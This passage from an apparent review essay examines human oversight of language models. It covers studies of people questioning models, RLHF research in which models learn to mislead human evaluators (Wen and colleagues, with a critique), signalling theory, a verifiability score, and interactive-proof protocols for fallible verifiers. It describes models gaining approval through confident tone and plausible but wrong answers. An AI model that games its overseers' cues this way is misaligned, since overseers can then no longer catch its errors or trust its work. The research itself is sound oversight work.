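Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which people's own knowledge would help them less. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. The researchers had tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the questions beforehand and arranged for each person to receive three that it answered correctly and one that it got wrong. Participants gave a probability for each answer, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then gave new probabilities. The researchers told them that the model was usually right and recommended the techniques that Bowman's participants had used.

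Participants' accuracy rose substantially, from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but they would have reached 75% by accepting the model's original answer every time. The shortfall was statistically significant (p = .007). The initial 55% on two-option questions suggests that participants knew about 10% of the answers and guessed the rest. If they had answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the others, they would have scored about 77.5%.

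People did distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent. Over the conversation, the odds they gave to the model's original answer typically rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong, so talking to the model tended to move them towards its answer even when it was wrong.

Participants' final answers were right in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong, a catch rate of 37.5%. Together with the overall accuracy, this implies that they accepted about 82% of the model's right answers. These rates give a d′ of about 0.60, which indicates a modest ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and a c of about −0.62, which indicates a tendency to accept the model's answers.

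### Reasons or contradictions?

Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations, along with the participants' notes, to see how people had avoided the model's mistakes.

| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both | 40 |
| Model supported the right answer this time and did not overtly contradict itself | 20 |
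| Participant learned nothing useful | 6 |
| Participant apparently entered the opposite of what they meant | 4 |
| Participant already knew the answer | 1 |
| Participant asked an outside source, against the rules | 1 |

In the 20 cases where the model had changed its answer, a participant who deferred to it would have been right. These cases also help to explain why people moved less towards the model's original answer when that answer was wrong. If participants had always followed the answer the model gave them, and it had switched to the right answer in only these 20 of the 192 cases, the typical rise in odds would have fallen from 4.5-fold to about 3.3-fold. This would account for a good part of the drop to 2.2-fold without any judgement by the participants.

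The other large group, of 40 conversations, is the best evidence that questioning a model can expose its mistakes, but it mixes two kinds of success. A participant who learned enough about a rule of evidence to apply it to the case was following reasons, while one who asked the same question twice, got different replies and chose the other option was using inconsistency as a cue. With only two options, a participant who stops trusting the model's wrong answer can pick the right one without understanding either.

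Inconsistency is a harder cue to fake than tone or length because it depends on the content of the model's output. But it works only if the model contradicts itself more when it is wrong. Recchia and colleagues warn that it would fail with a model that is skilled at deception, or one that is sincerely and consistently mistaken. Shi and colleagues found a case where consistency gave overseers little information about whether an answer was right. They had a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, answer each question five times. On a test of spotting sabotage by AI agents, it gave the same answer all five times on 62% of questions. A randomly chosen right answer would be more consistent than a randomly chosen wrong one only 56% of the time, where chance is 50%.

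Recchia and colleagues also tested whether a participant's way of questioning could help without the participant. They showed GPT-3.5 each person's conversations, told it to imitate that person's strategy, and gave it 72 new questions on which it normally scored 75%. One participant's conversations raised the score to 84.9%, the closest anyone came to the ten-point gain that would have earned a bonus. These conversations were especially long and seem to have worked by making the model reconsider its first answer. If so, the gain came from extra reasoning by the model, and a developer could get it without a human overseer.

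### Seeing the case for both answers

Before the conversation, half of the participants also read two arguments by GPT-3.5, one for each answer. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others. Recchia and colleagues had predicted that the arguments would make people improve more, but found no significant effect on improvement. Still, only the people without the arguments did significantly worse than the model, whose accuracy was 75%.

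The arguments made people more cautious about the model. The odds they gave to its original answer rose about threefold, compared with fivefold for people who had not seen arguments for both sides. In an unplanned analysis, people with the arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong (p < .001), with no comparable loss when it was right. If both groups were equally accurate on the questions the model got right, the overall four-point difference in accuracy implies a difference of about 16 points on the quarter of questions it got wrong.

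People who had seen both arguments nevertheless scored worse on how close their probabilities were to the truth. The others scored better because they had put more confidence in a model that was right three quarters of the time. So when a model is usually right, overseers who defer to it can do better on scores based on confidence.

### Research that raises confidence in wrong answers

Participants in the first experiment had about seven minutes per question and could not look anything up. For a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, paid them $17.50 per question, and gave each of them 48 questions on the same subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received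 a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

The lists did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Experts who looked at the questions GPT-4 had got wrong judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

In both groups, participants moved towards GPT-4's answer when they read it and again when they researched it, even when the research was on a wrong answer. Many treated finding no evidence against the answer as a reason to believe it. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

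That can be a sensible inference in a single case. Suppose research exposes a third of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who starts out 75% confident and finds nothing wrong should become about 82% confident. But confidence should drop to zero for the third of wrong answers that are exposed. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 55%, but in the experiment it rose.

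Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and each one that checks out may make the whole seem more reliable. This could happen with one of the questions, which asked for the better of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The translations differed in a single word, and looking up two words would show what the difference meant. GPT-4's list included both words, but it also suggested checking the parts the two translations shared. Confirming those parts doesn't help determine which translation is better, though it may well make GPT-4's answer look more trustworthy.

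The evidence for bias has limits. GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the questions. The researchers had also adapted the material so that nobody could find the answers by searching for the exact wording, and honest research may have led to the wrong answer on some of the questions.

Ten additional people did the same research without any AI and scored 73%, about the same as everyone else. Two of them scored 87.5% and 89.6%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Research alone was about as accurate as GPT-4, so if the two made even partly different mistakes, people with both should have been able to do better than either, but they didn't. Seeing the answer may have led people to stop judging independently, though this is only weak evidence because the ten were not randomly assigned and their scores varied widely.

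Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than when they were simply shown the answer a frontier model actually preferred and its argument for it. The consultancy setups that debate has beaten are easier to beat, because the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time, so judges gain nothing by deferring to it.

### Help that removes corrections

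The October 2026 study by Shi and colleagues shows the harm from lost independence on a much larger scale. The researchers, led by a group at Sampura Research with co-authors at several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The questions resembled real oversight work, such as deciding whether an AI system had been deceptive or whether a household robot should carry out a plan. Three people answered each question without help, three with one kind of assistance, and three with another.

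One kind of assistance was the Gemini system that filled in parts of a question for the raters. The other was up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short rationale. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid Sonnet's confidence in each, so that raters could not simply pick the one with the highest confidence. They used the most common answer among the three raters.

With Sonnet's help, the raters' overall accuracy barely changed, going from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on the about 1,370 questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, or from about 500 right answers to about 280. They gained about 190 right answers on questions that Sonnet had got right, which nearly offset the loss in the overall figure. Those gains are of little use to a developer who already has Sonnet's answers.

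The robot plans give a more direct measure of the catch rate, because raters only had to say whether the robot should go ahead. Accuracy on detailed, unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's, while accuracy on safe plans rose. Raters became more willing to approve both kinds of plan, just as overseer X became more willing to accept answers.

Offering alternatives did not protect raters from Sonnet's mistakes. On one set of questions about deception, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, raters who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time. They could not see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they may have found its case for the wrong answer more convincing, or the wrong answer may have been tempting anyway. In one example, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and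 told its manager that it had taken the tips into account. The answer key counted this as honest, and all three unaided raters agreed. All three raters who saw Sonnet's rationale for each verdict called the agent deceptive, though they were less confident than the unaided raters.

Gemini's method often left raters little to contribute. On questions about different cultures, it filled in 96% of the parts itself.

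Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and could not establish that they had assigned people at random. Within each set of questions, different people worked with and without help, and only 11 people judged the robot plans unaided. Some of the fall in corrections could therefore reflect differences between the participants. But accuracy fell by about 16 points on the questions Sonnet got wrong, and the corresponding fall with Gemini was about 14 points. To explain both falls, the differences between raters would have to be large and in the same direction both times.

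They also describe two errors in their data that had produced false effects. On one set of factual questions, they had at first compared about seven unaided raters per question with three who had help. A larger group votes more accurately, so assistance looked harmful. On the cultural questions, their software had discarded a quarter of the unaided answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format. This error accounted for most of the apparent benefit of Gemini's help.

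The corrections matter because people and models make different mistakes. Unaided raters corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight sets of questions, even though Gemini was more accurate overall. Someone who always knew whether to believe Sonnet or the unaided raters would have been right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tried many automatic ways of choosing, most based on how confident the model and the raters were. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination of model, raters and questions after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below simply using whichever source was better.

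## What happens to cues when a model is trained for approval

In most of the experiments so far, people's judgments of the model's answers did not change the model, but in training they do. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the developer trains a second model to predict people's ratings and then adjusts the first model so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) points out that an output can get a high predicted rating without being correct, and that people may make the same mistake as the second model.

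Training for approval makes a model do more of whatever raters approve of, whether that is reasoning soundly or sounding confident. Sounding confident is usually much easier. A model may lack the abilities it needs to solve a physics problem that it used to get wrong, but it can leave "probably" and "might" out of any explanation. A cue can therefore lose its validity because overseers relied on it.

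### The 100 answers after training

Overseer Y judges only by tone, accepting an answer when its explanation is unhedged. At first, 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones have unhedged explanations. Suppose the developer then trains the model on Y's verdicts until 95% of all its explanations are unhedged, while its accuracy stays at 75%.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted (of 100) | 72.5 | 95 |
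| Correct verdicts (of 100) | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| Errors caught (of 25) | 12.5 | 1.25 |
| Correlation between the cue and being right | 0.29 | 0 |

Y now accepts 11.25 more right answers and catches 11.25 fewer errors, so accuracy doesn't change. It also stays at 72.5% throughout training if the unhedged share rises three times as fast among wrong answers as among right ones, as it does here, because there are three times as many right answers. A developer would see approval improve by 22.5 points and no sign of a problem in Y's accuracy at any stage.

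Training may also make the model more accurate. If 85 of the 100 answers were now right, Y would give 81.5 correct verdicts, nine more than before, but would also accept 14.25 wrong answers, up from 12.5. Y would accept fewer wrong answers than at the start only if the model were right more than about 87% of the time.

### When a signal stays informative

Economists have studied when a signal stays informative even though the sender can manipulate it. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered employers who cannot observe applicants' productivity and judge them by their education instead. He showed that education distinguishes more productive applicants from less productive ones only if the more productive ones can get it with less money or effort.

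In his numerical example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. Suppose an employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. More productive workers net 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 if they get the education, compared with 1 if they don't. Less productive workers would net only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so they do better without it. The employer can then tell the two groups apart, even though education makes nobody in the example more productive. If education cost everyone *y*/2, both groups would get it and the employer couldn't tell them apart.

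A signal that takes no effort to send can still be informative if the sender and receiver want similar things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a well-informed sender whose message influences what a receiver does. In equilibrium, the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies, and the reports are more informative when their preferences are closer.

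Suppose a model can tell how likely its answer is to be right, all probabilities from 0% to 100% are equally common, and the model does best when the overseer's estimate is 10 points too high. An overseer who knew this would not believe an exact figure. But the model could credibly report whether the probability was below or above 30%, and the overseer would then estimate 15% or 65%. If the probability were 30%, the model would do best with an estimate of 40%, which is equally far from 15% and 65%, so it gains nothing by misreporting which side of 30% the probability is on. If the model did best with an estimate 25 or more points too high, it could not credibly report anything about the probability.

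A model that earns a reward for every accepted answer has a conflict of interest, since it does best when the overseer believes every answer is right. In *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets*, Spence (2001) similarly argues that signals in trade are simple when both sides want to communicate accurately, but that their incentives usually align only imperfectly when buyers cannot easily detect quality.

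For a model, the nearest equivalent to cost is how hard it is for training to produce a feature in explanations of wrong answers. Training can produce unhedged wording as easily for wrong answers as for right ones. It cannot produce a derivation that leads from true premises to a wrong answer without a false step. But this helps only if someone would notice the false step. Otherwise, a flawed derivation earns the same approval as a sound one, and the appearance of rigour is just another surface cue.

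In these economic models, the receiver also knows what the sender wants and ignores a signal once it stops being informative. Y does neither, and misses errors for as long as Y keeps trusting the tone.

### Assertive text and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether tone affects the ratings that developers train on. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of texts by several language models, while another marked each text for particular kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

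Hosking and colleagues then had the models answer in either an assertive or a cautious style and compared the crowdworkers' error counts with their own careful annotation of a subset. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive texts. They thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than texts in the models' normal style, when they contained fewer, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims. A cautious tone was a misleading cue in that comparison. The experiment did not completely isolate tone, because changing a model's style also changed the content of its answers.

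Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive a text seemed and its rated quality. They could not say which caused which, since better texts may also seem more assertive. They offer only preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. Meta's Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality, but the two models differed in many other ways. The comparison also shows that quality and assertiveness can vary separately, so a developer might be able to raise one without the other.

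A year later, *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) reported a correlation of only 0.064 between how assertive a model's explanations were and how certain the model was internally. An automatic measure scored assertiveness, and its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with people's impressions. Signalling theory predicts a weak link like this for a feature that takes no effort to add, but the result does not show that training was responsible.

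### Approval before and after training

Wen and colleagues directly measured how training a model for approval affects human evaluators. They trained small models (about seven billion parameters each) to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the story questions, they used two versions of the reward model, which predicts human approval. One had learned from people's judgements of answers to such questions, and the other from general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests. This reward agreed with human verdicts almost as closely as people agreed with each other.

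Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, with the story in front of them, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether the model produced an output before or after training.

| | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific approval | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
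| Stories, general approval | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more often correct after training, so we can estimate how much of the added approval went to wrong outputs. Accepting a wrong output raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while accepting a right one raises approval and lowers error. If correctness did not change at all, the programs' entire gain of about 14 points in approval came from wrong programs. For the story answers with general approval, wrong answers account for about 8 of the 9 points gained. With task-specific approval, people accepted fewer right answers than before, and by the end their judgments were less accurate than a coin toss.

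So the evaluators had become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. If they had only become more lenient, they would have approved more of the right outputs too. Nor had they become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterward. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

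In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code and found that it had cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answers to about 86–88% of the questions. The model that predicted approval did not see the stories at all, so training could reward answers for sounding plausible but had almost no way to reward them for being right. The code had also cut short roughly a third of the programming problems.

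Chandna and colleagues repeated the general-approval training on story questions, using a newer model and giving both models the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left it at about 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance. They did not repeat the human study or correct the other two settings. Wen's team replied that they had left out the information deliberately, because real evaluators with little time cannot check long texts either.

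The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes people worse at judging a model. It does not undermine the measured effect on people, which occurred when the model could gain approval but mostly could not get the answer right. Signalling theory predicts that cues will fail under similar conditions. The corrected training shows that a model can learn to be right when it has the necessary information and the reward depends on being right. But developers want human feedback on problems that are too hard for people to check, where the reward may again depend more on plausibility than on correctness.

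Chandna and colleagues did not measure whether the better model's remaining mistakes were harder to spot. Even if they were as hard to spot as in the original study, people would accept fewer wrong answers overall. At 49% accuracy, with people accepting 46.7% of wrong answers, about 24 of every 100 answers would be wrong but accepted. At 72% accuracy, with people accepting 70.2% of wrong answers, about 20 would be.

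### A score for whether justifications expose errors

Neither approval nor accuracy can reveal that people have stopped catching errors. Zhu and colleagues propose a score, balanced verifiability, that could. It compares verdicts on an answer alone with verdicts on the same answer and its justification. The verdicts without a justification sort the answers into four groups: wrong answers that the rater accepted (FP), wrong answers that the rater rejected (TN), right answers that the rater rejected (FN) and right answers that the rater accepted (TP). In each group, *v* is the share of verdicts that are correct once the rater has the justification, and the score is the average of the four:

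v_bal = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP).

A rater who accepts everything scores 0.5, the average of 0 on both groups of wrong answers and 1 on both groups of right answers. A rater who never changes a verdict also scores 0.5, with 0 on the two groups they had misjudged and 1 on the other two. The score rises above 0.5 only if justifications correct mistaken verdicts more than they spoil correct ones.

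Overseer Y would score 0.65 before training and 0.50 after, assuming that unhedged wording is equally common in the answers Y would have accepted without an explanation and in those Y would have rejected. So the score provides a warning that accuracy did not. But like d′, it cannot distinguish reasons from valid cues.

Zhu and colleagues used three small AI models as raters because collecting enough human verdicts would be expensive. They first compared the models with 19 undergraduates on 40 competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance with only about 150 verdicts in each condition. The AI raters were right 55.0% of the time when they saw only the answer and judged it immediately, and 85.0% when they could reason first. When they also saw a justification, they were right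 84.8% of the time without reasoning first.

The researchers used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to compare the AI raters' judgments with the students'. Agreement was moderate, at about 0.5, in the two arrangements they then adopted, where the raters reasoned before judging answers alone but judged answers with justifications immediately. Because agreement was only moderate and the students judged only mathematics, it is uncertain whether the scores below would hold for people, particularly on factual questions.

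#### Before and after preference training

Zhu and colleagues followed two open models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, through their training. After general pre-training, each model learned to imitate good example responses. Preference optimisation then trained it to favour the preferred response in each pair, and further training produced the final version. Tulu's score on school arithmetic problems fell from 0.854 after the imitation stage to 0.823 after preference optimisation. Raters who had wrongly accepted an answer when they saw it alone corrected themselves 71.7% of the time before preference optimisation and 60.2% of the time after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made all the responses more fluent and so removed signs that had revealed wrong answers.

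The results below average the fuller figures in the paper's appendix over both models and all four benchmarks. They give equal weight to answers that raters at first judged correctly and answers they at first judged incorrectly.

| Training stage | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Balanced verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 55% | 72% | 0.63 |
| After imitation | 69% | 73% | 0.71 |
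| After preference optimisation | 76% | 69% | 0.73 |
| Final | 76% | 71% | 0.73 |

After preference optimisation, raters rejected a smaller share of wrong answers, by four points on average, and accepted a larger share of right ones. Both changes appeared for both models on every benchmark. This is mostly a shift towards leniency, like overseer X's, with no loss of sensitivity on average. The overall score fell only on the arithmetic problems.

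Over the course of training, raters became much better at recognising right answers and stayed about as good at rejecting wrong ones. This counts against the paper's conclusion that training leaves verifiability flat or makes it worse. We would also expect this result if training improved the reasoning, because a right answer with a clear derivation is easier to confirm. The set of wrong answers also changed between stages. Tulu got about 34% of the arithmetic answers wrong after imitation and 18% after preference optimisation, and the remaining mistakes were probably on harder questions. Raters might have missed a larger share of them even if the writing had not changed.

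#### Stronger and weaker models

The same difficulty affects a comparison of seven finished models. On the arithmetic problems, Llama3.1-8B was right 77.9% of the time and scored 0.804, while the much stronger DeepSeek-V3 was right 95.9% of the time and scored 0.569. Raters who at first accepted DeepSeek-V3's wrong answers corrected themselves only 7% of the time after reading its justifications, compared with 60% for Llama3.1-8B. Zhu and colleagues found lower scores for stronger models on all five benchmarks, with exceptions. On the competition problems, for example, Llama 4 Maverick was right 90.3% of the time and had the highest score of the seven (0.833).

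A strong model makes few mistakes, and they tend to be on the questions that are hardest to judge. On an easy benchmark, some apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key. The score is designed not to depend on how rare mistakes are, but their rarity also matters to an overseer. In every 100 answers to the arithmetic problems, the raters would let through between 5 and 9 errors from Llama and only 3 or 4 from DeepSeek-V3. But DeepSeek-V3's justifications were almost no help to an overseer trying to catch its errors.

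### Rewriting the justifications

Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite the justification for each answer without changing the answer itself. Rewriting might expose errors if fluent writing hides them, but numbering the steps, making the style more formal or simplifying the language brought no consistent benefit. All three lowered the scores on the arithmetic problems.

Making explanations sound uncertain when the model was least confident did not help much either. The gains were typically below 0.02, and making every explanation sound uncertain usually worked about as well. The models' measured confidence evidently contained too little information about which answers were wrong.

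The first method that helped, reflect-and-rephrase, compares a response with other attempts at the same question. A model notes where the attempts disagree, then rewrites the justification to sound less certain about the doubtful steps. On mathematics, this raised the score for all three models tested, by 0.024 to 0.083. Raters who had at first accepted a wrong arithmetic answer from Tulu corrected themselves 60.6% of the time with the rewritten justification, compared with 42.4% with the original. The method did not reliably help with factual questions. Attempts at a calculation tend to go wrong in different places, but Zhu and colleagues suggest that a factual justification consists of separate claims that each need a separate check.

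For factual questions they used oracle-rephrase, in which a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked every claim in the justification. The rewritten version included a visible note wherever a claim was wrong or impossible to verify. Scores rose by 0.026 to 0.086 for all three models on both factual benchmarks.

Unlike the changes of style, both methods add information that the original justification lacked. But neither result shows that raters followed the reasoning. Reflect-and-rephrase makes hesitant wording depend on whether repeated attempts disagree, so it may only restore tone as a valid cue. With oracle-rephrase, a rater can do well by trusting Claude's notes. Researchers could test these explanations by showing raters the answer with only the notes or only the hedges and measuring how much of the gain remains. If a developer later trained the rewriting model for approval too, its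 hedges could lose their meaning in the same way. Some developers instead train models to write reasoning that a weaker reader can check.

### Can overseers relearn?

Spence's employers see how productive people are after hiring them, then revise their beliefs about what education indicates and change the wages they offer. If overseers also correct their beliefs after seeing results, a cue that has lost its validity will mislead them only for a while.

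About 17% of the answers Y accepted were wrong before training, and 25% were wrong afterwards. To notice this change, Y would need to check accepted answers against the truth. Even if Y knew the old rate exactly, it would take about 200 checks to have a good chance of detecting the change. On hard questions, each check may need an expert.

People may also fail to learn from feedback. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) asked 4,600 people in six experiments to tell personal profiles written by early-2020s language models from those written by humans. In the three main experiments, people were right 50–52% of the time. Telling them after each answer whether they were right did not help (51.2%), nor did paying them for accuracy (51.6%).

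They agreed with one another slightly more than chance would produce, so they were not guessing at random. Some of their shared cues were valid. They suspected profiles that were nonsensical or repetitive, and the AI had written more of these. But they also suspected profiles with grammatical mistakes or long words, which people were more likely to have written, and trusted profiles that mentioned family, although this did not indicate who had written them. A rule based only on whether other readers had found a profile nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time. Dropping the flawed cues would therefore have helped a little, but the valid ones were weak, as in lie detection.

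Jakesch and colleagues also showed that selecting profiles by flawed cues can make AI writing seem more human than human writing. They used the earlier verdicts to predict which new AI-written profiles people would judge to be human, then showed people the profiles with the best predictions. People called these human 65.7% of the time, but called profiles that people had actually written human only 51.7% of the time. The selection had not made the AI any better at describing a person. Similarly, more persuasive AI consultants lowered judges' accuracy, and human advisers who competed for buyers became more certain without becoming more accurate.

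Even overseers who learn may have to keep learning, because later models could invalidate the cues they have picked up, as Jakesch and colleagues warn. If Y stopped trusting unhedged wording and began to look for defined symbols, for example, further training on Y's verdicts would make defined symbols more common in wrong answers too. How long the new cue stayed useful would depend on how often the developer retrained the model and how hard it was for the model to produce the cue without the reasoning behind it.

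Y could detect that tone no longer meant what it used to, without knowing which answers were right, by counting the unhedged explanations. Before the change, 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones had unhedged explanations, so even a model that was always right would have left out hedges only 80% of the time. If the questions were of the same kind as before, a rise to 95% could not come from greater accuracy alone. Y still could not tell from the count which answers to reject.

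## Protocols in which approval depends on the reasoning

By counting unhedged explanations, Y can learn that a cue has failed, but not what to use instead. A lasting protocol would have to work even when a model has learned to produce whatever overseers tend to approve of. In the 1980s, computer scientists studied the similar problem of how a weak computer could check answers from a powerful, untrusted one.

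### Completeness and soundness

In an interactive proof, a powerful *prover* tries to convince a weaker *verifier* that a claim is true. The verifier asks questions, choosing some at random, and then accepts or rejects the claim. The protocol is complete if an honest prover can nearly always convince the verifier of a true claim. It is sound if no prover, whatever its strategy, can convince the verifier of a false claim except with a small probability.

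A cue only has to work on average to be useful. Soundness is a much stricter standard, because it requires the overseer to catch errors at some minimum rate even when the model writes the most misleading explanation it could.

Random checks can set such a minimum. Suppose one of a solution's 20 steps is false. An overseer who picks five steps at random after the model has written the solution has a 25% chance of picking the false one. The model can't lower that chance by moving the false step or sounding more confident. Y, who judges answers by tone, caught 50% of wrong answers before training and 5% afterwards. The random check would catch 25% both times, provided the overseer recognises the false step on reading it.

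A critic who points to the false step, as in debate, saves the overseer this search. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Saunders and colleagues (2022) found people spotted about 50% more flaws in a summary when they saw a model's criticisms of it. But this works only if the critic finds the flaw and reports it. An overseer could follow up the critic's objections and also check a few steps at random, which would give some protection if the critic failed.

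Checking more steps lowers completeness. If the overseer wrongly faults 2% of sound steps, they will reject about 10% of correct solutions when checking five steps and about 33% when checking all 20.

### Overseers who make mistakes

The classical theory assumes that the verifier performs every check perfectly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyzes what happens when the verifier is a person who sometimes makes mistakes.

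In their main example, a model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no clashes. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that two particular sessions with the same speaker don't overlap. The organiser then repeatedly picks one requirement at random and compares it with the records. Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the organiser performs correctly. With 100 requirements, at least one of which the schedule breaks, *q* is 0.99. If the organiser performs each check correctly with a probability of at least *c*, a false claim passes with a probability of at most

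q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The organiser keeps a score that starts at 1 and divides it by q̄ after every passed check. The organiser rejects the schedule if any check fails and accepts it once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerable risk of accepting a false claim. For a risk of 5%, the score has to reach 20.

This limits the risk because the score for a false claim can't rise on average. It grows by a factor of 1/q̄ with a probability of at most q̄, and otherwise drops to zero. A score that starts at 1 and doesn't rise on average has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. The limit holds whatever answers the model gives.

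But random checks are inefficient for finding a single flaw in a long list. If the organiser performs 90% of checks correctly, q̄ is 0.991, and the score reaches 20 only after 332 passed checks. Going through the list twice would take 200 checks and would miss a clash about 1% of the time, if the organiser's slips were independent. If every slip led to a rejection, even a sound schedule would almost certainly be rejected before it passed 332 checks.

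Random checks work better when any error shows up in many places. To test whether a large matrix is the product of two others, a verifier can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. If the claimed product is wrong anywhere, the two sides will differ at least half the time. In Zhang and colleagues' example, five such checks limit the risk of accepting a wrong product to 3.3%, compared with 6.2% when a person does the full multiplication once. These figures depend on assumptions about how often people make mistakes. If the full multiplication were somewhat easier than Zhang and colleagues assume, its risk would also fall below their 5% target.

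Having people check an argument one step at a time may not make their verdicts reliable. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Answers that survive a few errors

Some tasks depend on human judgement at many points. A long contract, for example, may be acceptable only if a lawyer would approve its passages. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) ask whether a single AI prover could convince a verifier that such a document is acceptable if the verifier consults the human expert only a few times.

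They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no protocol can do this for every task. If the outcome depends on every judgement being right, the verifier has to check them all. Chen, Kalai and Xi show that it is possible when the outcome is *robust*, meaning it stays the same even if a small share of the judgements are wrong. To change the outcome, a prover must then falsify more than that share, so a random sample is likely to include some of the false judgements. If the outcome could change only when more than 5% of the judgements were wrong, 60 random checks would have at least a 95% chance of finding a false one, however long the document was.

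A rating that averages hundreds of separate judgements may be robust in this sense, but a mathematical derivation is not, because one false step can ruin it. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making other tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people. This would help with scattered mistakes, but not if a confident tone misled most of the voters in the same way, since the theory defines the right answer by the human's judgement.

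Debate instead uses a second model to point out the flaw. Shah and colleagues warn that debate will fail if an honest debater cannot efficiently counter bad-faith arguments, for instance when a flaw is too well hidden for either model to find.

### Evidence without a verdict

The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, one of the most thorough tests of what to show an overseer, used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict and treated the share of runs that gave it as the fact-checker's confidence.

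The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of several unaided people. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the fact-checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the fact-checker could help people with the sentences that were hard for it. They compared ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked unaided, eight saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, and one saw a simple debate between two full outputs, one for the sentence being accurate and one against. The table compares some of these groups with the unaided group.

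| Shown to raters | When the fact-checker was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Debate | No clear change | No clear change |

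Only the group shown search results and quotations did significantly better overall than unaided people, with 73.3% correct against 69.3%. In the groups shown both reasoning and a verdict, over-reliance roughly cancelled the gains. Showing the verdict alone caused no significant harm. These raters' accuracy fell somewhat when the verdict was wrong, but the study may have been too small to confirm the drop.

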